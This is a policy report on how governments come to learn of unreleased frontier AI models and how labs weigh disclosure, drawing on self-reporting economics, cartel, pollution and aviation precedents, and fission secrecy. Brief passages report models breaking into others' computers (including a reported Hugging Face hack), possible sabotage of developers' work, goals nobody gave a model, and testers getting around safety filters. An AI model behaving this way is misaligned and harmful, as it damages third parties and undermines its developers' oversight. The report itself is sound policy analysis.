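# When governments learn of a powerful AI system: effects on a lab's secrecy, investigation and oversight

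## How a government can learn of an unreleased AI system, and what it can then do

Labs, the companies that build and run the most capable AI models, use new models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models. Until a lab tells outsiders, including governments, what a model can do, only its staff know. By 2026 the strongest models could find unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. Governments want to learn of such an ability early so they can warn people or use it themselves.

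It is hard to establish from outside how far a lab's unreleased models surpass its released ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two labs, the American makers of Claude and ChatGPT. They said that both labs have models far more powerful than those they have released. The sources are anonymous and many of them are alarmed, which is a reason to discount their descriptions a little. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

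### Models in use before release

A lab's use of its own model is usually called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Internal deployment may come before release or, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes, last for the model's whole life.

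Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, use a wider definition that covers any model doing privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. The narrower definition suits a discussion of models that a government does not know exist. The wider one is useful because an official who buys access to a model still does not learn what its makers do with it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that the version used inside a lab can be very different, since labs often run "helpful-only" variants that comply with any request, and may let a model write experimental code or start training runs.

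The time between first internal use and release is known for a few models. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before its public release, which Guzman (2023) covered in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* on 14 March 2023. Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026 and gave the model to a small group of partners six weeks later, on 7 April. Although this interval was shorter, it may well have kept more capability out of public view, since Anthropic called Mythos Preview a larger jump in capability than most of its earlier releases. Anthropic's latest public Risk Report at that point discussed nothing stronger than Claude Opus 4.6, so an official who relied on it in March would have underestimated the lab's capabilities.

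Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, a system that appears to be more powerful than its best released model and that staff use "heavily" for coding and data generation. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models like this one. It voluntarily disclosed Model 2 in a risk report on 14 August, about a month after the end of the period the report covered, which was 15 July according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

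Labs may wait longer before releasing future models. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 interviewed researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves and only 20% expected public release. One participant thought that a lab would hold back its largest model and use it to train cheaper ones for sale. The sample is small, but Mills also describes a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Safety concerns can also delay a release. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after concluding that the model's cyber abilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold.

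Outsiders can learn about a released AI model from users' complaints, researchers' tests and competitors' studies. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use generates no such signals, so regulators lack the information they need to start the oversight that would get them that information. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill, has this problem. It would let officials demand a lab's code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and enough to run a copy of it), but the officials would first have to know which company to ask. Nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site.

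METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, explains in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that thieves may steal an unreleased model's weights, employees may misuse the model, and the model itself may pursue goals that nobody gave it while it has access to the lab's systems. Labs have begun to run checks before using models internally. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before opening Mythos Preview to staff, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra lists an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. But labs run these checks themselves, and can do so without any government official learning that the model exists.

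### Seven routes to an official

A lab has the most control over how a government learns of its system when it briefs officials voluntarily. It picks the date, the guests and the demonstration, and officials learn about the system's abilities as the lab chooses to present them. In April 2026 OpenAI spent about a week briefing federal agencies, state governments and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that about 50 federal cyber defenders attended one event in Washington. The product, GPT-5.4-Cyber, was already going out to selected customers, so many of these officials got no early warning from the briefing.

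A lab that briefs the government can't control how officials and their allies react. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Some of Trump's allies blamed that warning for the scrutiny that followed. Other labs presumably noticed, and a lab that expects candour to bring restrictions has a reason to brief the government later or in milder terms.

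Under a testing agreement, the lab and the agency settle the timing and officials get to use the model. They learn about its abilities first hand, and perhaps about some of its misbehaviour, while the weights can stay on the lab's own machines. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, to examine risks such as cyberattack, loss of control and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The weakness is that most such testing happens before *release*, when the lab may already be using the model internally. METR objected in January 2025 that a test held after internal use has begun does nothing to prevent internal misuse. An agreement tied to a release date also provides no occasion to test a model like Model 2.

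A legal duty to report sets the latest date by which a lab must tell the government, though the lab still judges whether an event or a model falls under the rule. Kwon and Casper find that the California and New York laws explicitly cover internal use but leave key words such as "extensively" undefined, and that both require summaries of risk but not the underlying evaluation data. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment at all. Officials who learn of a system through mandatory reports receive the lab's own account and have no independent means of checking it.

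A government may also learn of an unreleased model in a way no lab would choose. The model may break into someone else's computers, and the victim may notice and call the police before the lab understands what happened. According to Mills, unreleased models were behind the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. In such cases, officials see the misbehaviour first and have to infer from it that the model exists and what it can do, while the lab still holds the best evidence. After three incidents involving Anthropic's models, US Representative Greg Casar complained to the company that nobody outside could evaluate its assurances about its safeguards while it withheld the logs.

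A whistleblower, an employee who goes to the authorities without the lab's approval, chooses when to report and can bring documents on anything from a model's existence to a suppressed test result. But one employee usually sees only part of a large company, and reporting puts their career at risk. California's law protects certain employees who report, but New York's did not when Kwon and Casper compared the two in January 2026.

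With a press leak, the sources and the editor decide when the government finds out, and it does so at the same time as the public, the lab's competitors and foreign intelligence services. The article by Mills shows the limits of this route. Readers learned that stronger models exist and that insiders fear them, but got no test results and nothing that an agency could act on directly.

Finally, a government can learn of a system through intelligence work. The agency controls the timing, and the lab may never find out that the government knows. The agency could obtain anything from an overheard remark to the model's weights, since a foreign service is the sort of "motivated actor" that METR worries about. American agencies face legal limits on spying on American companies, so spying by a foreign government is more plausible. Successful espionage leaves little public record, so any estimate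 of how often it happens is guesswork.

### Who in government hears it

Information about an unreleased AI system reaches particular government offices, and three of them recur in the cases of 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the same work for the British government. Both are civilian bodies that depend largely on the labs' cooperation, which can be extensive. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave both bodies non-public versions of the filters that screen harmful requests, and that the testers found ways around the filters, which the labs then used to strengthen them. The National Security Agency (NSA), by contrast, belongs to the Defense Department. It intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, so it has an interest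 both in fixing software flaws and in exploiting them.

| Audience | What it can do to a lab | What keeps it quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian testers (CAISI, UK AISI) | Examine a model if the lab agrees; no power of their own to stop a release | The agreement with the lab, and laws on trade secrets |
| Regulators | Demand filings, impose fines, in some fields require a licence | Legal protection for business secrets, with exceptions |
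| Law enforcement | Obtain records by subpoena, search premises, seek charges | Secrecy during an investigation, which mostly ends in open court |
| Intelligence agencies (NSA) | Collect abroad, advise on defence; no general authority to give a private lab orders | Classification, with criminal penalties for leaks |
| Legislators | Ask questions, hold hearings, write laws; committees can issue subpoenas | Little, except on classified matters |
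| State governments | Pass and enforce their own laws, protect their own networks | Exemptions from open-records laws |
| Foreign allies | Regulate sales on their own territory, warn their own defenders | Conditions set by the lab or by the government that shared the news |

The order in which a lab tells officials therefore matters. A lab that goes to the NSA first has told people who may be unable to pass the news to a state governor. A lab that answers a member of Congress should expect newspapers to report its answer. Casar's letter set a deadline of 15 September 2026, but it is not a subpoena, and a single legislator has little power to compel a reply. UK AISI is a domestic tester for British labs but a foreign ally for American ones.

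### What an informed government can do

The options run roughly from the mildest to the most drastic.

- Do nothing, and leave the lab to its plans.
- Test the model, as an executive order of June 2026 allows for up to 30 days before release.
- Advise: tell the lab what to fix, or tell hospitals and banks what to patch.
- Restrict who may use the model, or when.
- Investigate what the model or its makers have done.
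- Classify what officials have learned, so that repeating it becomes a crime for those who hold it.
- Buy access, or refuse to: Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had just affirmed its ban on Mythos.
- Take control of the lab, openly or by degrees.

No government has yet tried to nationalise a frontier lab. Stix and colleagues mention in passing that governments might "soft-nationalise" labs, and expect that most concerns about internal deployment would remain if they did. The US government has already restricted access to a model, however, and used less formal legal power than one might expect. The June order described labs' participation as voluntary. Later that month, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with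 officials approving access customer by customer. Such a request is hard to decline when the government can also ban a product. OpenAI complied, but said in a statement quoted by O'Brien that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

Most of these options don't inform the public, and some add government secrecy to the lab's own. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, found in August that many details of the new American review process were confidential. The White House finalised its framework for testing frontier models that month but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration, which then declined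 to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. These cases raise the question of whether telling a government ends a lab's secrecy or only means that the government keeps the secret too. The evidence comes from economic models of self-reporting, the histories of nuclear fission and cryptography, expert judgement, the texts of laws, and the cases of 2026.

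## Economic models of self-reporting, and tests of them in other industries

Self-reporting means telling an authority about one's own breach or danger before the authority discovers it. Factories report illegal emissions, pilots report near misses, and members of price-fixing cartels report their own crimes and their partners'. Since the early 1990s, economists have modelled why anyone would do this and what an authority should offer in return. Their models need some adjustment for AI labs, mainly because a lab that keeps quiet about a powerful model may not have broken any law.

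### A discount for confessing

The standard model comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a factory can save money by dumping waste in a river. The authority catches a fraction p of the factories that dump and fines each of them F. A factory that cares only about its average costs dumps if doing so saves more than the expected fine, pF. If p is 10% and F is $10 million, the expected fine is $1 million.

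Now the authority offers a smaller fine, r, to any factory that confesses before an inspector arrives. A factory that has already dumped compares the certain fine r with the $1 million it expects to pay on average if it stays silent. If r is $999,000, every factory that dumped does slightly better by confessing. The offer hardly weakens deterrence, because it lowers the expected fine for dumping by only $1,000, and the authority saves the cost of finding the factories that confess. Kaplow and Shavell add that offenders who dislike risk also benefit, because they exchange an uncertain fine for a certain one.

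The discount for confessing has to be about the right size. If the reduced penalty, r, is above $1 million, nobody confesses. If r is $200,000, everybody confesses, but factories that would save between $200,000 and $1 million by dumping now find it worthwhile. The authority also has to keep inspecting. If it closed its inspectorate because it was receiving so many confessions, the confessions would soon stop.

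Later models reach different conclusions about the best discount. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) reviews two by the economist Robert Innes. In one, confession leads to an earlier clean-up, which can justify a bigger discount, although firms may then take less care to prevent the harm. In the other, offenders spend money on hiding what they did, and a discount also reduces that spending. Both points matter for AI, because an early warning about a model that finds software flaws gives defenders time to patch them, and a lab that wants to hide a model has to restrict which of its staff can use it.

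### A lab with an undisclosed model

For a lab there is often no fine to discount, but the comparison is similar. Let C be the cost of telling the government: delay, restrictions on who may use the model, and the risk that officials leak what they learn. The US export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is one example of what can happen to models that a government knows about. Let B be the benefits of telling, such as help in guarding the weights against thieves, government contracts, and leniency if something later goes wrong. Let q be the chance that the government finds out by itself, and L what the lab loses if it does. The lab tells if

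C − B < qL.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that telling the government costs a lab $300 million in delay, $200 million in lost customers and $100 million for the risk of leaks (a 10% chance of a leak that would cost $1 billion). Telling also brings $250 million in benefits, so its net cost is $350 million. The lab expects to be ahead of its rivals for a year and estimates a 20% chance of being discovered in that year, which would cost it $1.5 billion. The expected cost of silence is therefore $300 million, less than the net cost of telling, so the lab stays silent. It would tell if it put the chance of discovery above about 23%.

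| Illustrative case | Net cost of telling | Expected cost of silence | The lab's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $350 million | $300 million | Stays silent |
| Stronger whistleblower protection: q rises to 30% | $350 million | $450 million | Tells |
| Harsher treatment of labs that tell: C rises by $200 million | $550 million | $300 million | Stays silent |
| The lead lasts three months: q falls to about 5.4% | $350 million | $81 million | Stays silent |

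Better whistleblower protection makes a lab more likely to disclose even if nobody blows the whistle, because the lab expects that somebody might. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends such protection together with mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents, and warns that otherwise a lab could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. In the formula, protecting whistleblowers raises q, and a duty to report raises L because the government can then punish a lab for failing to report.

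If the government treats labs that come forward more harshly, the chance of discovery needed to make a lab disclose rises from 23% to 37%, and the whistleblower reform in the table would no longer be enough. The factory analogy is weakest here, because the authority in Kaplow and Shavell's model sets the penalty for self-reporting, r, and keeps to it. A government that has just learned of a model able to attack hospitals has strong reasons to act, whatever it promised beforehand, and the lab can predict this. The lab then can't be certain what will follow if it confesses, and a cautious lab may prefer to stay silent because it understands those risks better.

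A short lead favours silence because the government has less time to find out (the table assumes that discovery is equally likely in every month). Leaks also cost the lab less, since rivals will soon catch up anyway, but even if leaks cost nothing, telling the government would have a net cost of $250 million. A two-month delay does more harm when the lead is short, since it takes up most of a three-month lead but only a sixth of a one-year lead. If the government could punish concealment that it discovered years later, the length of the lead would have little effect on q.

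Fraud investigations offer some evidence of how a leak to the public might harm a company. Today's General Counsel's *Moral* (2019) summarises research on companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated for financial fraud between 2002 and 2005. Even when the commission never found them guilty, companies that disclosed the investigation saw their share prices fall and often fired their chief executives. The commission already knew about these cases, so the losses came from the public finding out. But companies could choose whether to disclose, and those that did may have been in worse trouble to begin with.

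### The penalty for looking

The discussion so far has assumed that the lab knows what its model can do. It may not know, and the law can give it a reason to avoid finding out. The legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman warned in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) that holding firms liable for their employees' wrongdoing can discourage them from monitoring for it, because monitoring prevents some violations but also produces evidence of those it doesn't prevent.

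Suppose that a firm that never audits itself has a 10% chance of a serious violation, and that the authority detects 20% of violations. The firm's expected liability is 2% of the fine. Auditing halves the chance of a violation to 5%, but leaves records that raise the detection rate to 60%. Expected liability rises to 3% of the fine, so auditing leaves the firm worse off even before counting the cost of the audit.

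Leniency can fix this, but it has to be generous. A firm that finds a violation will confess if the reduced fine is below 60% of the full one, which is what it expects to pay if it keeps quiet. But a firm will only look for violations if the reduced fine is below 40%, because a 5% chance of paying 40% equals the 2% it expects to pay if it doesn't look. If the reduced fine were half the full one, any firm that found a violation would confess, but no firm would look.

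*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) describes how polluters can audit themselves more cheaply and effectively than regulators can, but fear that the results will be used against them. A lab that tests whether its model can break into a power company's network is in much the same position. The test leaves a record that a court can demand or an employee can leak, whereas a lab that never ran it can truthfully say it did not know whether the model could.

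Labs do have other reasons to test. They can hardly sell a cyber product without measuring what it does, so the problem is probably worst for tests with little commercial use, such as checking whether a model would sabotage its developers' work. Stafford also describes a model by Lana Friesen in which firms audit only if they intend to repair what they find, and some then repair it without telling anyone. A lab that behaved this way would test only for faults it could fix, and would tell officials about only some of them.

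### Why silence does not give a lab away

In theory, labs might give up secrecy without being forced to. Suppose the danger of their hidden models is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and officials impose a burden on each lab of $1 million per point of expected danger. If every lab is silent, officials assume the average, 50. A lab whose model scores 10 would rather prove it and bear a burden of $10 million than $50 million. Once all the labs below 50 have disclosed, officials expect 75 from the silent ones, so a lab at 60 also has a reason to disclose. This continues until only the most dangerous model is undisclosed, and officials can identify it from its lab's silence. Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked it out in 1981 for sellers who know the quality of their goods.

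Unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose proving how dangerous its model is costs a lab $10 million in leaks and lost time. If labs with danger levels above t stay silent, officials assume their average level is (t + 100)/2. A lab exactly at t is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when t + 10 equals that average. This gives a t of 80, so the most dangerous fifth of models stay hidden. At a cost of $30 million the most dangerous 60% stay hidden, and at $50 million or more no lab discloses.

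Uncertainty about whether a lab has anything to disclose has a similar effect. A lab can prove that it has a model but can hardly prove that it has no others. If half of all labs have no hidden model, and officials therefore don't find silence very suspicious, labs disclose only hidden models below about 27 on the scale, even when disclosure is free. On-site inspections or an inventory of computing hardware could help by showing officials which labs' silence is suspicious.

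These examples assume that officials penalise danger. A lab seeking a defence contract may instead want to look as powerful as possible, and would then disclose its strongest models first. The same briefing could both help and hurt the lab if one agency wants to buy the model and another wants to restrict it.

### What happens when rivals know

A lab also has to consider what its competitors learn. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between n teams to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so skimping on safety helps a team win. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

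A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others are doing.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level, s. A team that cuts safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The expected gain, seε/μ, equals the expected loss, ε/n, when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, teams are completely safe.

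When each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. When every team knows the others' capabilities, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters. The leader reduces its safety level to Δ/e, at which point the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and almost none when it is barely ahead.

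The table applies their formulas to two examples with two teams each.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, high enmity (e = 1, μ = 2) | Risk of disaster, low enmity (e = 0.2, μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 19% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, but labs in 2026 test their own models and cannot return to it, so the relevant comparison for them is between the lower two rows. Publishing capabilities adds to the danger when teams are bitter enemies, but can reduce it when they can live with one another's success. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that teams may need to agree to slow down.

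If a lab tells only the government, its rivals learn nothing new and the risk in the model stays the same. The risk falls only if the government acts, for example by setting a minimum level of safety or getting teams to merge. If the government leaks the information, the risk in the high-enmity race rises from 33% to 42%. Officials can also reveal the secret by acting on it, since a sudden warning to banks or a new restriction on one lab suggests to other labs that a rival has a powerful system. A leak of the weights would be much worse than a leak of test scores, because it could reduce the leader's advantage, Δ, to zero. If every team knows that Δ is zero, the leader's safety also falls to zero.

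In principle, a government that knew every lab's hidden capabilities could help by telling a leading lab with a comfortable margin that it had time to be careful. But a leading lab that received no such message would conclude that the race was close, which is the harmful thing for it to learn.

The exact percentages deserve little weight, because teams in this model race once, cannot stop, and learn only about capability. Much of what a lab would tell a government concerns danger, such as a way its AI system misbehaves, and rivals who heard about that might well become more careful.

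### Evidence from cartels

Price-fixing cartels provide the best-known test of leniency. In August 1993 the US Justice Department revised a leniency programme that had long been ineffective. The new version gave automatic immunity from federal prosecution to only the first company to confess and its staff. By the late 1990s the department detected cartels mainly through applicants for immunity, and more than 50 other authorities have since adopted similar programmes.

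Nobody can count the cartels that escape detection, so a rise in confessions does not show that there are fewer cartels. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, therefore modelled how leniency should affect the number that prosecutors discover. Discoveries should jump at first, as existing cartels confess, and later fall below their old level if fewer new ones form. Miller applied the model to the complete set of US indictments and information reports (charges that prosecutors file without a grand jury) over 20 years, and found a pattern consistent with both better detection and more deterrence. However, the study relies on one policy change in one country, and federal guidelines had introduced precise formulas for cartel fines not long before, which may also have affected the results.

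Other studies are less encouraging. Levenstein and Suslow analysed the more than 500 cartels that the Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They found that the stronger amnesty policy had no significant effect on how readily cartels broke up, though it had some association with fewer cartels forming. Steffen Brenner (2009) found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 programme made collusion more difficult, but most of the data predate an important revision in 2002.

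Zhou and Gartner's *Delays in Leniency Application* examined European Commission decisions issued over 16 years and found that conspirators often apply for leniency long after their cartel has collapsed. By then secrecy earns them nothing, and they have less to lose by confessing. This is a problem for anyone who hopes self-reporting will give early warning, and it contrasts with officials' frequent description of leniency as a race to confess first. A lab could likewise wait to report a model fully until its rivals have caught up.

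### Evidence from polluters

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy in 1995. A facility that finds a violation, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60, can have the punitive part of its penalty waived or reduced. It must report before the agency announces an inspection, and the violation must not have caused serious harm. The EPA waives the punitive part entirely if the facility found the violation through an audit or a similar systematic check, and reduces it by 75% otherwise. The policy therefore rewards firms for looking for violations as well as reporting them, which is roughly what Arlen and Kraakman argue for.

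*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) counts nearly 3,500 facilities that disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. It finds that inspectors enforcing the Clean Air Act paid less attention to facilities after they disclosed, and that those facilities' compliance improved. The later version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), also reports better environmental performance and concludes that the facilities deserved the lighter treatment. However, firms chose whether to take part, and those that did may have been planning to improve anyway.

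Stafford found a similar reward in data on hazardous waste. Facilities that disclosed were less likely to be inspected afterwards, although the agency had never promised this. Facilities with poor records gained most in Stafford's data, while those with good records gained most in Toffel and Short's. The different laws involved may explain this, but it remains unclear whether a trusted lab or a distrusted one has more to gain by disclosing.

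The formula implies that fear of discovery makes firms confess, and on balance the evidence favours the view that inspections encourage confession, though by an unknown amount. Stafford found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose violations. Toffel and Short cite their own companion study, in which facilities reported more often after an inspection, after a prosecution, or when a special programme had singled them out for scrutiny. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compares 551 companies that disclosed violations between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that regulators had caught, and finds no evidence that inspections and enforcement increase disclosure. But regulators must have looked at the companies they caught, so a comparison with that group could easily hide the effect of inspections on other companies.

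A bigger problem is that the typical disclosure was minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico examined the cases filed under the policy from 1994 to 1999 and found that more than 90% concerned failures in reporting or record-keeping. They suggest that some firms may have disclosed small violations to distract regulators from larger ones or to put off inspections.

The policy's design offers a simpler explanation. The EPA still collects the money a firm saved by breaking the rules, because otherwise firms could profit by violating first and confessing later. A firm therefore gains little by confessing when those savings make up most of the penalty. A lab's unreleased model may be worth billions of dollars, far more than any fine that leniency could cancel. A version of the Audit Policy for AI labs would probably bring in many reports about late paperwork and few about the model itself. It also would not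 cover a lab whose model had already done serious harm.

### Evidence from aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched its safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports of errors and near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. In return, the FAA waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reported them promptly.

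People often cite this programme as a model for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in discussing incident reporting, mentions the programme's immunity provisions and the danger that people tire of filing reports. It recommends starting with a narrow definition of what to report, so that many trivial cases do not hide the important ones.

Yet there is little proof of how much the aviation programme achieves. Toffel and Short quote a 2004 finding by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, that the FAA and NASA had "no formal national evaluation program" to measure its effectiveness. Flying has become much safer since 1975, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so it is unclear how many accidents the programme has prevented. It does show that people will report their own mistakes for decades if the recipient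 of the reports protects them.

### From thousands of firms to a few labs

Under a cartel leniency programme, members fear that a partner will confess first and take the only immunity on offer. A lab with a secret model has no such partner. The nearest equivalents are its employees and the companies that test or host the model, so an AI version of the programme would have to reward them for coming forward. Offering immunity to the first lab to confess would help only if several labs were hiding the same thing, such as an agreement to conceal a dangerous test result.

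The chance of getting caught, q, is also different for AI labs. The EPA was already inspecting facilities before the Audit Policy existed, and firms had some idea of how often inspectors came. No comparable inspectorate visits AI labs, so q is low and hard to estimate. A government that copied only the penalty discount would leave out the inspections, which matter more.

Labs, like polluters, can expect to deal with the same regulator for years, so the effect of repeated dealings carries over, perhaps even more strongly. One harsh response to a confession would hardly be noticed among 3,500 facilities, but every frontier lab will study how the government treats the first one or two that come forward. If one lab's candour led to a ban, the others could be put off for years, because there would be too few other cases to reassure them.

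Having so few labs also makes confidentiality harder. NASA can remove a pilot's name and still have a useful report, because thousands of pilots could have written it. A report that an unreleased model can take over a power grid could come from perhaps three or four labs, and their rivals would soon guess which. Governments could copy the separation between the body that receives reports and the body that can punish. The United States has done this only in part. CAISI has no power of its own to stop a release, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also decides whether a lab needs a licence to export its models.

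## Historical precedents: nuclear fission and public cryptography

An AI lab with a very capable model may well have something the government wants for itself, unlike the polluters, pilots and cartels that economists have studied. So did the physicists who studied uranium in 1939 and the computer scientists who studied codes in the 1970s. Their discoveries mattered to national security, they had broken no law, and American officials found out while the work was still at universities. The US government took over fission research entirely, but the cryptographers kept publishing.

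### Fission: telling a government that was barely interested

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If a neutron could make a nucleus release two more neutrons, each of those could do the same to another nucleus. Szilard first told a government about this by patenting his ideas. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning that the ideas might lead to explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. In 1935 he proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and suspected that anyone who took out patents was after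 money.

At the end of 1938 scientists in Germany discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. Szilard, by then in New York, tried to persuade Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep fission work secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard wrote that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

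Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February 1939 because Joliot's group was probably doing the same experiments. The letter said only that a cable about secrecy might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so in March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to hold the papers back.

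On 31 March Szilard's circle finally cabled Paris with a definite plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists agreed to support the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

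Joliot's group refused to keep its results secret, for reasons that an AI lab could give today. The group believed that a bomb was many years off, which was true of the only design anyone had then considered, several tons of natural uranium. Joliot also disliked scientific secrecy on principle. If the group kept quiet and others did not, it would lose the credit and perhaps its funding for work on nuclear power. It doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia, or that papers passed around four countries would stay out of Germany. An inaccurate American press release further weakened the case for secrecy by suggesting that the main result was already public.

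On 22 April the group published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart writes that Szilard's plan had come "within an inch of success". That may overstate it, since the general idea was already public. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, calls the possibility of a bomb "common knowledge" in 1939.

Still, some governments heard of the danger because their scientists had learned of it from the French paper, which appeared in an open journal. George Thomson read the paper and decided to warn the British government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two other scientists wrote independently to the War Office.

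The American government was harder to interest. According to the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard asked the Army and the Navy for around $35,000 to buy graphite and uranium, and both declined. He then turned to Albert Einstein, whose letter to President Roosevelt reached the White House on 11 October 1939. Roosevelt created a committee, which met ten days later, promised $6,000, and did very little for months. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor but asked it not to print the paper yet. Einstein wrote that the paper would be published if the government was not interested. This led to another meeting, where officials asked Szilard to withhold the paper.

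Szilard also wanted the committee to organise secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists might censor themselves. So for at least six months after learning of fission's military potential, the US government left secrecy to the scientists who had alerted it.

### Censorship, the Army and surveillance

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, acted on the admiral's suggestion. Around the beginning of June 1940, he got a committee of the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to look into censorship. As chairman of its uranium subcommittee, he then wrote to journal editors, proposing that they send him papers on fission before printing them. His subcommittee would release harmless papers and circulate sensitive ones to a few researchers. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with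 their original dates so that authors would not lose credit. Within a few weeks, this voluntary scheme controlled everything that Americans published on fission. The *Physical Review* did not print the withheld papers until 1946, according to APS News (2024).

Some of the results the physicists withheld were very valuable. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. A senior Columbia colleague asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi agreed, although he had lost his temper when Szilard suggested the same thing earlier. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption, got the wrong answer, and switched to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart says only that publication "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war, which seems about right,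 since the German programme had many other problems.

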